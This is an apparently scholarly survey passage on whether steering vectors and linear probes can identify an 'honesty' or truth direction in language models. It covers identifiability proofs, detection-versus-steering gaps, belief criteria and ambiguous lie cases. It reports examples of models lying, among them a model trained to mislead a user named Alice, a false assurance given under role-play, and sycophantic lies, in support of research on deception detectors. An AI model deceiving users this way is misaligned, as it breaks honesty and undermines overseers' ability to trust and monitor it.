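Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers respond smoothly enough for the approximation to hold, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. But their proof also needs a vector u that the later layers ignore, which these assumptions don't guarantee. With about 50,000 possible tokens and 4,000 numbers per activation, J could in principle respond to every direction. They argue that it responds to far fewer, but they estimate this from how activations vary, not from J itself, and acknowledge that they haven't shown that the two agree. Pushing along a direction in which activations hardly vary could still have a large effect.

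J also changes with the prompt, but the proof holds only if the later layers ignore u on every prompt. Suppose the output equals the first number on factual questions and the sum of both numbers on questions about the model's own conduct. Adding either (1, 1) or (1, −1) raises the output by 1 on factual questions. On questions about conduct, adding (1, 1) raises it by 2 and adding (1, −1) has no effect. Two vectors that have the same effect on the prompts a researcher tests may therefore transfer very differently to other prompts.

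To test the prediction, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a middle layer for traits such as formality, politeness and truthfulness. They compared each steering vector with the same vector plus a random one at right angles to it. According to the workshop abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the altered vectors kept 95 to 100% of the original effect. The match was poorer for truthfulness, where average scores with and without the random addition differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts like those used to compute the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath blame a noisy classifier, but random noise in the scores would normally shrink a difference measured in standard deviations.

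They also measured the output scores directly, and the random addition clearly changed them. In Qwen, the truthfulness vector v moved the scores by a distance of 113, and adding an equally long random vector u moved them another 118. In Llama, the distances were 206 and 121. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the second distance is smaller than the distance between the effects of v and of an unrelated random vector. The ratio of the two was 0.67 to 0.73 for the five traits in Qwen, but geometry alone would produce a ratio in this range. If v, u and the unrelated vector all have length 1 and are at right angles, v + u is 1 away from v, while the unrelated vector is √2 away. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

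The experiments show that a trait score can stay almost the same while the model's output changes a lot, not that the later layers ignore most directions. A good steering score therefore can't identify one vector as "the" honesty vector. This helps explain how nearly perpendicular vectors, from different prompt formats or from gradient descent, could steer about equally well.

The ambiguity concerns what a vector represents, not how to compute it. Any two researchers who use the same contrast pairs, tokens and layer will get the same difference of means. Venkatesh and Kurapath list four further assumptions that could make the vector unique, each of which is hard to justify for honesty:

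| Assumption | How it would help | Difficulty for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Traits vary independently, do not follow a bell curve, and combine linearly in the activations | Statistical methods can then separate the traits | Instructed pairs make honesty vary together with obedience and tone |
| The true vector has few non-zero entries | Few such vectors could produce the observed effects | Single positions in the residual stream have no special meaning, so there is little reason to expect this |
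| Researchers observe the trait in several settings where its accompaniments differ | They can look for the part of the signal that stays the same | They need correctly labelled lies of several kinds |
| A known rule relates the vectors at different layers | Each layer adds a constraint | Someone must first establish the rule |

Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test whether any of these works. Using several settings seems the most promising, since researchers already collect different kinds of lies to test detectors.

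### Why the best detector may steer poorly

The best direction for detection depends on how much activations vary within each class. Suppose honest activations have mean m₁ and dishonest ones mean m₀, both follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix S, and the two classes are equally common. The probability density of an activation h in class c is proportional to

exp[−½ (h − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m_c)]

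The best possible classifier compares the two densities. In the logarithm of their ratio, the term hᵀS⁻¹h appears once for each class and cancels, leaving

(m₁ − m₀)ᵀ S⁻¹ h − ½ (m₁ᵀ S⁻¹ m₁ − m₀ᵀ S⁻¹ m₀)

The second part does not depend on h. The classifier is therefore linear, with weights

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

For example, let S = diag(1, 0.01), so that within each class the activation's two numbers vary independently with variances of 1 and 0.01, and let the difference of means be (1, 0.1). Dividing each difference by its variance gives w = (1, 10). The class means differ ten times as much in the first number, but the classifier gives the second ten times the weight because its variance is much smaller. Both differences equal one standard deviation, so the two numbers are equally informative.

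The table compares the two directions. For steering, each is scaled by Marks and Tegmark's rule, which matches the average scores of the two classes.

| | Optimal classifier, (1, 10) | Difference of means, (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the original data | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Shift when steering | (0.02, 0.20) | (1, 0.1) |
| AUROC on new data where the difference of means is (1, −0.2) | 0.31 | 0.76 |

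Steering with the classifier barely changes the first number and moves the second twice as far as the honest average. This will have almost no effect if the later layers mostly use the first number, but it will steer about twice as strongly as the difference of means if they mostly use the second. The derivation shows that the best detector and the best steering vector can differ, but not which direction will steer better, because it doesn't cover the later layers.

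The last row suggests one cause of reversed rankings. A small change in the second number's difference, from 0.1 to −0.2, reverses a classifier that was optimal on its training data. This can't be the only cause, because some probes built from differences of means also reversed, and Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was the better detector of deception on new datasets.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the gap between detection and steering in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so their estimate of S had no inverse. They therefore used

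w_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means. In the example above, setting λ to the average variance, 0.505, gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.29).

Each direction's steering effect was measured at a strength that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount, so that a direction couldn't score well just by disturbing the model more. For both truthfulness and sentiment, detection was best with λ near the average variance, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. On TruthfulQA, however, the direction that detected best shifted the model's preference towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

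But for sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, so the size of the gap depends on the concept. The truthfulness directions came from other TruthfulQA questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well either direction would transfer to a new task.

The derivation explains the repeated finding that logistic regression detects well but steers weakly. It explains less well the opposite result on sycophancy, where the choice of tokens may have mattered more. Different directions can also detect the same property. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) built two near-perfect detectors of questions about invented entities with a cosine similarity of only 0.11.

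### What would count as a belief

A direction can separate two sets of activations whatever the sets are called. Calling it an honesty direction also requires that the model have beliefs. Some critics deny that language models have beliefs, on the grounds that they only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system's goal doesn't settle how it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, but humans still came to track the truth about some things.

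Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a model can't collect its winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in the model's activations. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and does not depend on phrasing. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
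- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as a belief, in working out what to write.

Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a direction represents truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any usable test set. A representation of what scientists accept, or of what is easy to verify online, would also be accurate on that set. Coherence alone is not enough either, because the claims most Westerners believe may also be largely consistent with each other.

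The uniformity condition bears most directly on transfer. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if researchers have to flip a direction for some subjects, they are no longer reading it in the same way. A probe that reverses between datasets therefore counts against uniformity, even though flipping its sign would correct each result. Truth directions only partly meet the condition, because they transferred among five kinds of factual and ethical claim but poorly to sycophantic lies. A model that failed the condition could still have beliefs, since it might represent truth differently for different subjects.

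It is hard to test whether a model uses a direction as a belief, because a belief has no fixed effect on what the model says. An accurate belief can help a model either inform or mislead. Steering a model along a belief direction may therefore change its answers without making it more honest.

Even a perfect belief direction would not be an honesty direction. Let b be 1 if the model believes a claim and −1 if it disbelieves it, and let a be 1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. The model is honest when ab = 1:

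| Belief, b | Statement, a | ab | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Honest |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Honest |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Dishonest |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Dishonest |

Let b be the belief about a claim and a the statement made about it, each coded as 1 for true and −1 for false. The honest cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have an average (b, a) of (0, 0), as do the dishonest cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the two groups. A linear honesty direction can therefore exist only if the activations also contain a feature that depends on whether b and a match.

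### How a truth direction could arise in training

Ravfogel and colleagues show how a transformer can learn a related comparison, between a statement it reads and a fact it has memorised. They trained small models on sequences such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ, both answers in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are random. With many possible answers, the benefit of telling the two kinds of sequence apart approaches

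H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per prediction. That is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In their one-layer model, the subject adds a signal for the expected answer, and the answer that actually appears subtracts one. The two cancel if they match. Suppose the activation's first number is always 1, the second stands for Paris and the third for Rome. Transformers also rescale their activations, which here means dividing each one by its length:

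| Text | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Italy, Rome | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| France, Rome | (1, 1, −1) | (0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |
| Italy, Paris | (1, −1, 1) | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |

Before rescaling, the true activations lie exactly midway between the false ones, so no linear probe can separate the two. After rescaling, a linear probe can separate them using the first number alone. Rescaling also makes the model more confident in the remembered answer after a true statement, which improves its predictions.

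With ρ = 0.99, a trained one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The linear separation appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches. Larger transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same two stages.

Some evidence suggests that real text has the required pattern. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both marked as definitely not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. Llama-3-8B also behaved as the theory predicts. When it was asked to complete a sentence about the language someone speaks, the probability it gave to the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference of means between true and false statements tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

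The theory explains why a truth score might depend on earlier sentences, as Schouten and colleagues found. It also suggests that a truth vector may work partly by making the model treat the preceding text as reliable, which is different from making the model report its own beliefs.

Ying and colleagues noted that the theory leaves open how general a truth direction should be. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each English-language model on a single relation, such as where people work, and left transfer between relations to future research. They also defined the true answer as the one that appears most often with the subject in training text, so a widespread misconception would count as true.

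### When it is unclear whether a model is lying

Deception also involves more than a mismatch between a statement and a belief. Smith and colleagues distinguish behaviour that merely causes false beliefs from behaviour intended to cause them. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent. Like the opossum, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so automatically, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector of deliberate deception could then be right not to flag the answer, but a benchmark that labels the answer as a lie would count this as an error.

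Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying or writing fiction. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. When they told it that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself correctly.

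By contrast, it was hard to persuade Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen when the system prompt stated that it was Qwen, but not when the prompt told it to pretend. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that some prompts change a model's beliefs, while others only get it to play a role.

These ambiguities explain some of the disagreement between detection studies, because a probe may do well on one benchmark and badly on another that labels reflexes or role-play as lies. They don't explain every failure, since most earlier probes also failed the test with sums in square brackets, where there is little doubt about the model's own answer to 7 + 6.

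Checking a model's beliefs separately can also settle some cases. Smith and colleagues say that asking a question in several ways is often enough to find out what a model believes, unless it is lying consistently. In that case, researchers can look for behaviour that depends on the belief, as Cooney and colleagues did with their gender models. Smith and colleagues are hopeful about studying AI agents because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

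Even perfect labels would not guarantee that an honesty direction exists. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without any internal feature that represents them. Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether a language model's lies share a mechanism, and they do not expect simple reflexes to share one. If two kinds of lie have nothing in common inside the model, a direction computed from one will not detect the other, however carefully researchers choose the contrast pairs.
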